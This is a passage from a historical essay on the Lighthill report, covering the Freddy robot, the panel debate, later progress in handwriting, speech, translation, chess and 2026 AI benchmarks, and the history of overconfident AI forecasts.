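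Lighthill also thought general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems, although psychologists might find them interesting. He named none of them. The best known was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. It compared the present state with the goal, found a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start, so the next goal is to get a new battery.

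People do reason like this, and the method works for any subject. But for each new subject, somebody had to specify the possible states and actions, and which actions reduced which differences. With this help the program could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, though it could not discover on its own that cars need batteries.

Lighthill's last reason was less technical. He observed that people with very strong intellects but weak emotional drives and relationships are "singularly ineffective in the world at large". He argued that intellect has to work together with the capacity to feel and relate to others, because otherwise there is no way to see which problems are the right ones. He compared AI research to a horse that fails at the first fence and ignores the rest of the steeplechase. But he gave this argument no weight in his verdict and said it was enough to judge the work by its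 own aims.

### The panel's replies

McCarthy's main aim was to defend the research, whatever the robot's prospects. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he wrote that it should be enough to refute Lighthill to show that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments to answer them were worthwhile. His examples included how a machine should represent the laws of motion or somebody's state of mind, and how it could learn or take instruction. Answers would be valuable even if a general-purpose robot were a century away. He noted that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and asked why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years.

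His notes also contain a good answer to the complaint that AI researchers played with toys. He quoted the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists use drosophila, the fruit fly, because it breeds quickly and cheaply, and he asked whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants instead.

Comparing chess in AI to fruit flies in genetics assumes that results from the small case will carry over. They did in genetics, because flies and elephants inherit their characteristics by much the same mechanism. In 1973 nobody knew whether chess shared an equally useful mechanism with other tasks, such as cookery. For decades, results from chess carried over rather badly. In a 1997 review for *Science*, McCarthy himself complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their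 time breeding fruit flies to race.

McCarthy had a similar complaint in 1973. He thought the biggest weakness of current AI was what he called the "look ma, hands" syndrome, in which researchers were satisfied to make a computer do something no machine had done before. Too few of them designed experiments that would reveal anything about intellectual mechanisms in general. He considered British researchers no worse than others, although there had perhaps not yet been a British contribution to the theory of AI to compare with the British contribution to calculus. (Isaac Newton, who made much of that contribution, had held Lighthill's chair at Cambridge.)

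During the debate McCarthy also explained why he had invented the name "artificial intelligence". He and Claude Shannon had earlier edited a collection with the more modest title *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed that most of the papers they received were about automata. For the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, he chose a name that stated the long-term goal of human-level intelligence, so generality had been his aim from the start.

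Gregory's work offered an explanation for the trouble with hands and eyes. In *The Intelligent Eye* (1970), he had argued that perception is a kind of hypothesis. The brain infers a table from a patch of brown, including a hidden back leg and a top that will support a cup. If he was right, a robot needs a great deal of knowledge about objects just to see them. That would put the general-purpose robot further off, but it was also a reason to study vision by trying to build machines that see. Michie defended robots on similar grounds, as test equipment comparable to wind tunnels.

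In a letter to the producer, Dominic Flessati, McCarthy (1974) said that the BBC had edited the debate fairly to both sides and that the cuts had mostly improved it, even for scientists. His one complaint was that the BBC had cut a remark by Lighthill but kept McCarthy's joking reply. Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied that he didn't identify the field of AI with his own career. McCarthy regretted the cut because physicists and mathematicians could have used the remark to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism about AI. That seems reasonable, although the remark also suggests that Lighthill wasn't biased against AI, since he was equally pessimistic about his own field.

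### What Freddy could do

Michie's group had built probably the nearest thing in Britain to a general-purpose robot. They had begun with simulations, but as Pat Ambler recalls in the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*, they decided it would be much easier to build a robot and use the real world. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute similarly said that the most economical store of information about the real world is the real world itself, a saying Agar traces to a 1968 memo by Edward Feigenbaum.

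The robot, Freddy, had a hand made of two parallel plates, which hung from a bridge over a moving table. For its best-known demonstration, somebody tipped the parts of a wooden toy car onto the table in a heap. Later demonstrations added a toy ship. Robin Popplestone's *The Versatile Assembly Program*, by one of the builders, describes how the program worked:

1. A wide-angle camera, looking at the table from one side, found where the parts were.
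2. A second camera looked straight down at each cluster. The program traced the outlines, described them as edges and corners, and compared them with descriptions of the parts it knew.
3. If it recognised a part, the robot moved it to a reserved area of the table.
4. If it did not, it treated the cluster as a heap. It looked for something sticking out that it could grip without hitting anything else. If that failed, it grabbed at the whole heap, and as a last resort it pushed its hand through the middle.
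5. When it had found every part, it put the toy together, using force sensors to tell whether a peg was going into its hole.

Although the two toys took sixteen hours, this was an impressive piece of engineering. The routine for breaking up heaps handled arrangements that nobody had planned, and the team could teach Freddy a new part by showing it the part in each of its stable resting positions.

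Freddy assembled a toy from light-coloured parts on a dark table, which made the outlines easy to find. For the final assembly, it relied on a list of hand positions that programmers had worked out for that toy. The University of Edinburgh describes this kind of programming as very tedious and lacking in generality. Freddy was good evidence that a robot could assemble things by sight and touch, but much weaker evidence that a general-purpose robot was near.

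The researchers did learn something from the difficulties, so McCarthy's complaint about hands does not fully apply to Freddy. They went on to develop RAPT, a language in which a programmer could ask for the hole in a block to line up with a peg, and the computer worked out the positions. In the mid-1980s they tried to make it allow for uncertainty, since parts vary slightly in size and robots never move exactly as intended. The attempt failed because of a combinatorial explosion. Lighthill had been right to warn of this danger, though people at this laboratory had resented the warning most. If each of twelve pairs of surfaces might be touching, jammed or slightly apart, a program that reasons about every case has to consider 3^12, or 531,441, combinations.

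### Choosing the right problem

According to National Museums Scotland, Freddy's developers wanted it to do a few tasks much as a five-year-old would, but found they had underestimated how intelligent a child was. When they taught it to put scattered pieces into a box, it did so and then tried to tidy away the box.

This is a small example of what worried Lighthill. Freddy could work out how to move an object into a box, but could not recognise that the box was not one of the objects to be tidied. Some medical evidence also supports his claim about people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but felt very little emotion. At work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost one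 job after another.

McCarthy replied in his notes for the debate that perhaps only people should decide, "for the time being", which problems are worth solving. People have used most AI systems this way. A route planner, for example, finds a route to a destination the user has already chosen.

The reply is less satisfactory for large tasks, because the person who sets the task cannot also settle every smaller choice along the way. A robot that tidies a house has to decide whether a drawing on the floor is rubbish. But Lighthill was probably wrong that only feeling can guide such choices. A language model asked to put toys in a box would normally leave the box where it is, because people have written a great deal about what boxes are for. Training on human preferences also makes it favour some actions over others. Both influence its choices whether or not it feels anything.

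Lighthill listed an "emotional drive to win" among a human chess player's advantages over a computer. AlphaZero had only a number that its training tended to increase, yet it became far stronger than any person. Elliot's case shows that human brains rely on emotion to set priorities, but not that every system must do so. Lighthill's argument has more force for the largest choices, such as which scientific question deserves ten years' work, because people still make most of them.

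### Learning unfamiliar games

Lighthill's evidence against general programs was that they worked only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about the subject. A fair test of generality should therefore use problems for which nobody could have prepared the program, as the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He considered skill at a particular task a poor measure because developers can raise it to almost any level with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows.

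ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, applies this idea to small games on a coloured grid. The program receives no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. The games need no language or specialised knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and counting. The score depends on how many actions the program takes compared with people, so a program that wins only after long trial and error scores low. The General Problem Solver could not have started, because nobody supplies the goal or the list of differences. Lighthill demanded that a machine should see for itself what the problem is, and the test requires this on a small scale.

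According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games at the launch, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The software around a model, called the setup, passes it each new state of the game and may help it keep notes. Astra's 100 per cent run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

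The gap of nearly thirty points could matter to Lighthill's argument if the adapted setup included advice on how to approach such games, because people would then have supplied part of the intelligence. It would matter less if the setup simply let the model keep its notes in a form it was used to. Either way, the standard score of 70 per cent, eight months after the best score was under 1 per cent, is strong evidence that a single program can learn unfamiliar tasks without anyone preparing it for each one.

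The test's games are small and self-contained, every action has a definite effect, and a player who ruins a level can start again. In Lighthill's terms, their universe of discourse is closer to SHRDLU's table-top than to an office. Developers also knew for months what kind of games to expect, even if they had not seen the particular ones. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that a model can learn any job as a person would.

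Still, Lighthill wrote only of programs that could solve problems "over a rather wide field". The models that play these games also translate letters, write software and prove theorems, without a separate program for each task. By that wording, software has largely reached the goal he considered as remote as ever.

### Robots at work

Physical robots have also improved, but the evidence that they are general-purpose is weaker. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

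This was useful work in a real factory, which Freddy never did. Lighthill would probably have called it automation and judged it against conventional machines. By that standard, 96 per cent is modest. If the figure applied to each part and failures were independent, the robot would pack twenty parts in a row without a mistake only about 44 per cent of the time. The automatic landing system he admired had to be far more reliable, though its failures could also do far more harm than a dropped bracket.

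For a single repetitive job, a factory can often buy a simpler machine that is faster and more reliable than a humanoid robot. A humanoid is worth the trouble only if it can change jobs easily, perhaps packing brackets in the morning and clearing up a spill in the afternoon. Succeeding at one kind of work doesn't show that a robot can switch easily to another.

Another experiment that month covered more tasks but used a simulated robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on these tasks could easily be anywhere from about 51 to 71 per cent.

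In one respect this is the more remarkable of the two results, because the model mainly works with language and software. In 1972 nobody would have expected a program that answered questions about tax to also control a pair of robot arms. But it still failed four times in ten, and that was in simulation, which is easier than the real world because the programmer decides how slippery the floors are and the cables never wear out. Michie's group gave up simulation because the real world was easier to use than to imitate. Simulators have become far better since then, but a robot that succeeds in one can still fail on a real table.

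Lighthill's proposition holds up better for robots than for software. No published result shows a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house or workshop and do most of what a person could do there. But "mirage" is still the wrong word, because researchers have come closer to the goal. They have progressed from a robot that needed a new program for every toy to models that control different robot bodies and follow spoken requests.

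### Why robots trail software

The shortage of examples is one of the main reasons. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no similar record exists of what hands feel and do. Robot developers have to collect much of this data themselves, often by having people operate the machines. Videos of people at work help, but they do not record how hard anyone is gripping. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 15 billion hours to read the estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A thousand robots running day and night would take about 1,700 years to record that many hours. The comparison is rough, since an hour of video and touch readings contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

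Robots also have less time to compute a response. A language model can spend several minutes on a mathematical step, but a robot that has begun to drop a glass must react in a fraction of a second. Some designers therefore use a large model to choose the robot's actions and a smaller, faster one to control its joints. Errors are harder to repair as well. A program that writes bad code can try again a thousand times overnight, but when a robot breaks a glass, somebody has to sweep up and fetch another before it can try again.

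The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to improve their senses and movements, while abstract reasoning is recent and perhaps not very difficult once a machine is built for it. People notice the effort of algebra but not of picking up a cup, so they misjudge which is harder. Freddy's developers made that mistake about five-year-olds. Lighthill largely avoided it when he compared the goal of hand-eye research to the abilities of an octopus, but he took the slow progress as a sign that the research was not worth pursuing.

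Learning, however, has provided a way around the problem that stopped the Edinburgh group in the 1980s. A trained network takes the latest camera images, and sometimes touch-sensor readings, produces the next small movement, and repeats this a moment later. It does not have to list every way in which twelve pairs of surfaces might touch. If the peg catches on the edge of the hole, the network can respond without having reasoned about the catch beforehand. Its training limits how well this works, which is why the shortage of examples matters so much.

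## Which of the report's other predictions came true?

Robots still lack examples to learn from, but there were plenty for several other tasks that Lighthill assessed in 1972. People address envelopes, talk and translate documents every day, and much of this leaves a record.

Most of Lighthill's specific judgements describe what programs could do at the time, but they also implied forecasts because he was advising a body that had to decide which research to fund. He looked about 25 years ahead and declined to speculate beyond 2000, so 1997 is the fair date for judging his forecasts. The state of AI in 2026 shows which of the obstacles he described have lasted.

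### Handwriting

Lighthill wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach". In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on 7,291 handwritten digits from postcodes on American envelopes. It misread 5 per cent of 2,007 new digits. When the researchers set aside the 12 per cent with the least certain classifications, it misread 1 per cent of the rest.

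The network detected small features, such as the end of a stroke, by using the same detectors at every position in the image, so it had only 9,760 separate numbers to learn for its 64,660 connections. A detector trained on the top of a seven could also help to recognise a five.

Banks began using a later version to read cheques in 1996, and by 1998 it was reading several million a day. By the late 1990s the US Postal Service also had programs that read whole handwritten addresses. Once they had read the postcode and house number, they used the postal directory to narrow the street name to a few possibilities. Lighthill's judgement was therefore proved wrong near the end of the 25 years it covered. General AI models now transcribe ordinary handwritten notes, though they still make mistakes with old or untidy writing.

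### Speech

Lighthill wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He thought programs could learn from many speakers only if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion.

Researchers were already working on larger vocabularies. Students at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-I in 1972 to recognise continuous speech. They tested it on chess, which has a well-defined vocabulary and rules, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. By 1976 the university's Harpy program could handle 1,011 words, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*.

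IBM also started a speech group in early 1972. Frederick Jelinek took charge of it late that summer, just after the date on Lighthill's report. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for all its customers' needs, and hoped speech recognition would require a lot of computing power.

A large vocabulary understandably looked hopeless. If a program stores a separate pattern for each word and needs twenty recordings of each, ten digits take 200 recordings and 5,000 words take 100,000. Sentences are much harder, because a speaker can string together ten words from a vocabulary of 5,000 in about 10^37 ways.

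IBM's program learned the sounds that words share. English has roughly fifty basic sounds, so a hundred sentences of forty sounds each provide 4,000 examples, an average of eighty per sound. The program can then recognise a word that nobody has recorded, as long as its dictionary lists the word's sounds in order. Neighbouring sounds affect each other, and counting each sound with every possible sound before and after it gives 50^3, or 125,000, cases. The researchers avoided training the program on every case by grouping contexts that have similar effects.

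To choose between sentences, the program looked for the words *W* that gave the highest value of

*P(A | W) × P(W)*

The first factor is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce the recorded sound *A*. The second is the probability that anyone would say *W*. In "the ship went to port", "to" sounds the same as "too" and "two", so only the second factor can distinguish them.

A linguist in the group had promised to write "a little grammar" for the second factor, but never did. The group counted sequences of three words in a large collection of text instead. Since 5,000 words allow 125 billion such sequences, most never appeared in the text, and a simple count would have given them a probability of zero. IBM therefore mixed three estimates:

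*P(third word) = a × f₃ + b × f₂ + c × f₁*

Here *f₃* is how often the word followed the previous two, *f₂* is how often it followed the previous one, and *f₁* is how often it occurred overall. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word with frequencies of 0, 0.05 and 0.001 gets a probability of about 0.015, so the program can still recognise a phrase that never appeared in its training text.

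It also did not have to examine 10^37 sentences. As it worked through the recording, it kept only the best path to each point in its network of sounds and words, much as A* keeps only the best route to each crossing. Jelinek acknowledges that this could miss the best sentence, but the group accepted the risk.

By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe sentences from the company's correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, almost as fast as people read them aloud. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx removed both restrictions in the late 1980s for a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that by the late 1990s the vocabulary of dictation programs "essentially became unlimited". Users could no longer tell which rare words were in the dictionary,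 and the programs learned new ones with use.

The vocabulary limit had therefore disappeared by the end of Lighthill's 25 years, although accuracy took longer to achieve. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their neural networks got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. Brunton, Noack and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Machine Learning for Fluid Mechanics*, point out that people can now watch Lighthill's speech against AI online with captions generated by machine learning.

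### Translation

Recent research made Lighthill doubt that translation programs would become "versatile enough to be commercially valuable", because programs seemed to need detailed knowledge of whatever a text was about. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar argument in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" must mean a child's playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to try to give a program all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

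Lighthill was wrong about the commercial value of translation programs, which found paying customers, but right that no program of the period could translate unrestricted text well. The European Commission began using Systran, which relied on hand-written dictionaries and rules, in 1976. The search engine AltaVista offered it free on the web in December 1997. Its translations were often clumsy but still useful to people who could not read the original. Météo translated Canadian weather forecasts from 1977, and did so well because forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence.

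The more successful method came from speech recognition. In 1988 IBM began building a statistical translation system from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French (Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). If "poisson" usually appears in the French sentence when "fish" appears in the English one, and no other word does so as often, the program learns to pair them. Many experts distrusted the approach. Ney notes that in 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion.

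Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network in 2016. In the company's tests on several language pairs, this cut translation errors by an average of 60 per cent. Current language models usually translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly because they have learned about boxes and pens from text. They are much less reliable in languages with little written material. Lighthill was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but nobody had to enter that knowledge by hand.

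### Chess

Lighthill called the results of 25 years of work on chess programs discouraging. One of his listed sources, the Scottish champion David Levy, had bet a large sum on computer chess.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls beating McCarthy at chess in 1968, at a party during a workshop that Michie ran. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and Michie split the other side of the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later each bet £250 against Levy. Michie then doubled his stake, which brought the total to £1,250.

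In 1978 Levy defeated the strongest challenger, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ in Toronto. He played moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He lost only the game in which he dropped this strategy and tried a risky opening. Everyone who had bet against him paid except Kozdrowicki. McCarthy wrote that he did not mind losing the bet, because he had expected an intelligent program to win, and the real progress had come from brute force.

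McCarthy had written in his review of Lighthill's report that better searching would not be enough for master-level play, and that a program would also have to recognise patterns that corresponded to "chess ideas". But faster search took programs much further than either man had expected. Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989. In May 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

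Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes it could examine about 23 billion positions, enough to follow every line for about 12 half-moves with alpha-beta pruning. At 35 moves per position, the same search without pruning would have taken about 850 years.

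Lighthill had described this kind of program accurately. Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, and people had set most of the weights by hand. Grandmasters had prepared its opening moves. Lighthill also anticipated why a company would pay for it, writing that computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory over an able player to help sell their machines.

However, Lighthill was wrong to find the prospects for computer chess discouraging. The combinatorial explosion meant that each extra half-move required much more computation, but a program could beat the champion by searching about 12 half-moves ahead, and further along critical lines.

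Researchers in 1972 did not consider learning programs applicable to chess, and even in 1997 learning played only a small part. Deep Blue's designers raised the weights for the pawns sheltering the king before the match, after an automatic tool showed they had been set too low. Twenty years later AlphaZero overtook the leading conventional program after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. Silver and colleagues found that it also rediscovered the most common human openings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all the strongest earlier programs had combined alpha-beta search with rules specific to chess.

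### Computer tutors

The teaching machines of 1972 printed facts, asked multiple-choice questions and commented on the answers. Lighthill thought they gave quite good results for drill. Some researchers wanted tutors that would generate new material in ordinary language and respond to each pupil's difficulties. He called this goal "singularly untimely and unpromising", but only for the 1970s, and he was right about that decade.

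By 1997 more responsive computer tutors worked in narrow subjects. That year Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues described an algebra course that used one in Pittsburgh high schools. Pupils on the course scored about 15 per cent higher on standardised tests than pupils in comparison classes. The tutor followed a pupil's reasoning using rules written by hand and could not hold a conversation.

Lighthill's technical objection was that computers could barely converse about a table-top. That objection no longer applies, because language models can now discuss almost any school subject, though pupils won't necessarily learn from the conversation.

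### Staying close to the application

Lighthill's main advice was to tie research closely to the field that would use it. The histories of speech and handwriting recognition support him in one respect, because users supplied realistic examples and a clear test of success, as the post office did with envelopes to sort and IBM with letters to transcribe. Huang and colleagues think nothing helps most speech systems more than a very large body of text from the intended application. Dragon Systems, whose dictation program went on sale in 1997, spent 15 years trying to make the best recogniser that would run on the desktop computers of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute its success less to new algorithms than to simpler ones that gave good results for the computing power they used.

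But Lighthill also wanted researchers to specialise in the field and learn it in detail. Jelinek, an information theorist, recalls that only four members of IBM's original group knew anything about speech. Their methods worked partly because they were general enough to be used later for translation.

Lighthill's confidence in conventional engineering also made one of his forecasts too hopeful. He thought ordinary image-analysis programs would soon be able to examine cervical smears for signs of cancer, but American regulators did not approve the first automated systems until 1995. One of them, PAPNET, used a neural network to select 128 suspicious images from each slide for a person to examine.

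### The scorecard

| Subject | Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | By about 1997 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Wrong: machines read cheques and addresses | Machines read most ordinary notes |
| Speech | Learning feasible only for a tiny vocabulary | Wrong: dictation programs knew tens of thousands of words | Machines transcribe ordinary conversation |
| Translation | Poor commercial prospects | Wrong about sales, right about quality | Good for major languages |
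| Chess | Discouraging; learning not applicable "at present" | Wrong about prospects, right about human knowledge | Learned programs far surpass people |
| Conversational tutors | Too early in the 1970s | Right | Available for most school subjects |
| Cervical smears | Conventional programs could soon examine them | Too hopeful | Machines assist specialists |
| General learning systems with a large knowledge base | Unrealistic in the 20th century | Right | Language models learn from most subjects |
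| Close ties to applications | Greatly improve the chance of success | Partly right | Useful for data and testing, but general methods spread widely |

Lighthill was most accurate when he described existing programs or limited a forecast to a definite period, and least accurate when he treated the failure of existing programs as evidence about the task itself. He also overlooked that people produced many examples of handwriting, speech and translation, and that someone could say what the correct answer was. Tutoring has no equally clear record of which explanation made a particular pupil understand fractions.

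On speech and handwriting, Lighthill was largely right about the methods of 1972 and wrong only to extend his verdict to methods that nobody had yet developed. That does not explain his error on chess. Deep Blue mainly used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function designed by people, both familiar in 1972, and much faster hardware made them good enough to beat the world champion. Systran likewise became a commercial product with handwritten rules.

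Some of the methods that succeeded also predated the report. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published a search method for decoding messages sent over noisy channels, which IBM later adapted for speech. By 1970 Leonard Baum and colleagues had worked out how to train hidden Markov models, the statistical models that IBM used for sounds. These models represent a sound as a series of stages, with learned probabilities for what a listener would hear at each stage and when the next would begin. Researchers still had to apply these ideas to speech, collect recordings and wait for faster computers.

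Lighthill could hardly have foreseen all this in two months of reading, and Jelinek's group had barely started. But his evidence showed only that AI researchers had not yet found a way to recognise ordinary speech or handwriting. He called handwriting "completely out of reach" without evidence that every other method would fail.

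## Do today's promises about AI repeat the pattern Lighthill criticised?

Lighthill was too gloomy about handwriting and speech, but some of the people he was answering had been at least as wrong in the other direction. He wrote that publicised claims about AI had gone well beyond what most researchers expected, and that the failure of these "inflated predictions" had added to the researchers' embarrassment. This made him cautious about the new predictions being made in 1972. AI companies now make promises at least as large, to investors and governments with far more money than the SRC had.

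### The promises before 1972

The best-known predictions came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, in a 1957 talk to specialists in operations research that appeared in print the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length. Simon and Newell expected four things within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
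2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The predictions about chess and mathematics had clearly failed by 1967. Chess took forty years instead of ten. A program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, in 1996, though the program did not come up with the question itself. The prediction about music is harder to judge, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics would have to agree. Many psychologists did begin to describe the mind as a processor of information, but most of their theories were not about programs.

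When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon in 1998 where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon replied that he considered his list of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make the same ones again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Computers did eventually beat the chess champion and prove new theorems, as he had predicted, but a funding body that relied on his dates would have been badly misled. In 1965 he had also written that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

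Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* attributes the early optimism partly to a belief that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, researchers could find them in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other subjects. Many pioneers also thought it would take only a few years to work out how people think.

Marvin Minsky wrote in his 1967 textbook *Computation* that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A generation is a loose measure, but on any ordinary reading it ended before 2000. Minsky's reputation for wild forecasts also rests partly on a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky maintained that the magazine had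 misquoted him, as Daniel Crevier recorded in his 1993 history *AI*, so it would be unfair to rely on that quotation.

In a 1966 memo, Seymour Papert proposed that a group of summer workers build a significant part of a visual system. The eventual aim was for the system to name the objects in a scene, which took decades to achieve. The memo is the surviving document behind a popular story that his colleague Minsky told a student to solve computer vision over a summer, though Papert's proposal was slightly less unrealistic.

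The letters that Lighthill received in 1972 matter more to his argument, because the people who wrote them knew he was advising the SRC. He called these people "able and respected scientists" but did not name them. One letter described AI as another step in evolution. Others raised the possibility that an all-purpose intelligence would have as much knowledge as a person by the 1980s, and that machines would be more intelligent than people by 2000. No such machine existed by either date. Lighthill called these statements predictions, but the phrases he quoted refer to "possibilities", so the full letters may have been more careful than his summary.

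These letters were not typical of opinion in the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Roughly equal groups expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years or later still. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these forecasts could still come true. The 50-year forecasts ran out in 2022, so many of the moderate respondents were also too optimistic, though by much less. McCarthy thought in 1972 that human-level intelligence might take five years or five hundred, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing.

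Researchers also had reasons to tailor what they said to their audience. In June 1972 ten of them, including Michie, met at Lake Como to discuss threats machine intelligence might pose to humanity. They deferred any action until machines were more capable. Powell (2023), in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about such effects, and that worries about funding were part of their motive. If Powell is right, some of the field's leaders could make bold claims about what AI might achieve while being much vaguer about its possible effects on people.

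### How much do failed predictions count?

Lighthill accepted that people might prefer to judge robot research by its achievements instead of by early hopes. But because some people were still making wild predictions, he thought it wise to compare past predictions with results as well as consider the new ones on their merits.

A calculation illustrates how much past failures should lower confidence in a forecaster's next prediction. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be careful, with 60 per cent of predictions coming true, or an enthusiast, with only 10 per cent. With no track record, the next prediction has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. After four failed predictions, the forecaster is almost certainly an enthusiast, and the chance drops to about 12 per cent.

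But this treats the four failures as independent. If they all came from one mistaken belief, such as that intelligence has a few simple principles, they count more like one failure, and the chance drops only to about 25 per cent. It would also be unfair to hold Simon's record against a different scientist who wrote to Lighthill fifteen years later with different reasons. Failed predictions are therefore a good reason to doubt new ones, but less so when the people, methods or evidence have changed.

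Sutherland replied in the paper symposium by Lighthill and colleagues that the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had done. He wrote that it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in twenty-five years what took evolution a million. He also denied that the leading researchers were disenchanted, and said a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression. He said they had learned that the mechanisms of intelligence were richer than many people had thought, and he thought this made the subject more interesting.

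Sutherland was right about the research already done. Shakey's route-planning method is just as useful even though somebody had promised a better robot. But a research council pays for work in advance, so it has to estimate what the work will produce, and it often relies on the applicants for that estimate. Sutherland's own case for more support relied on the promise of the work as well as its achievements, and the accuracy of the applicants' past predictions was relevant to judging that promise.

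### McCarthy's concessions

McCarthy showed colleagues a draft of his review. One set of remarks, *Comments on JMC'S COMMENTS ON LIGHTHILL* (1974), is probably by Arthur Samuel, author of the draughts program, whose initials are on the computer file. The writer found the draft much too defensive and advised McCarthy to concede Lighthill's valid points and then define the field in his own way.

McCarthy's published review of the Lighthill report has a section headed "Did We Deserve It?" He thought Lighthill's attack on AI had failed, but that the field still had serious faults. The first was the "look ma, no hands" disease, a fondness for new feats that he had also criticised in his notes for the televised debate. Papers about such feats often didn't explain coherently how the program worked. His example was a newsletter that printed the results of a computer chess tournament as if the programs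 were human players whose thoughts nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what it had been examining instead, and how a later program could recognise the same kind of position.

McCarthy also criticised researchers for working only on theories that already had good mathematics. He complained that statistical decision theory had led people to treat perception as telling signals apart, when he thought it should describe what was there. This criticism has aged less well, because statistical methods later became very successful at perception, including describing pictures.

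Lighthill was most direct about the predictions that came with new general schemes for intelligent behaviour. He named Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and the programming language PLANNER as cases where belief that the scheme could handle any problem had led to published predictions of what computers would do and by what date. The goals might have been achievable if the schemes had been as general as their inventors believed, but they were not. He wrote that it would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI if such inventors expressed their hopes more guardedly.

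This largely concedes Lighthill's complaint but blames certain inventors instead of the whole field. It also identifies a more specific error than general enthusiasm. The inventors assumed that a method that worked on a few small problems would work on all the others, and they used that assumption to predict a date.

### What makes a claim an overpromise

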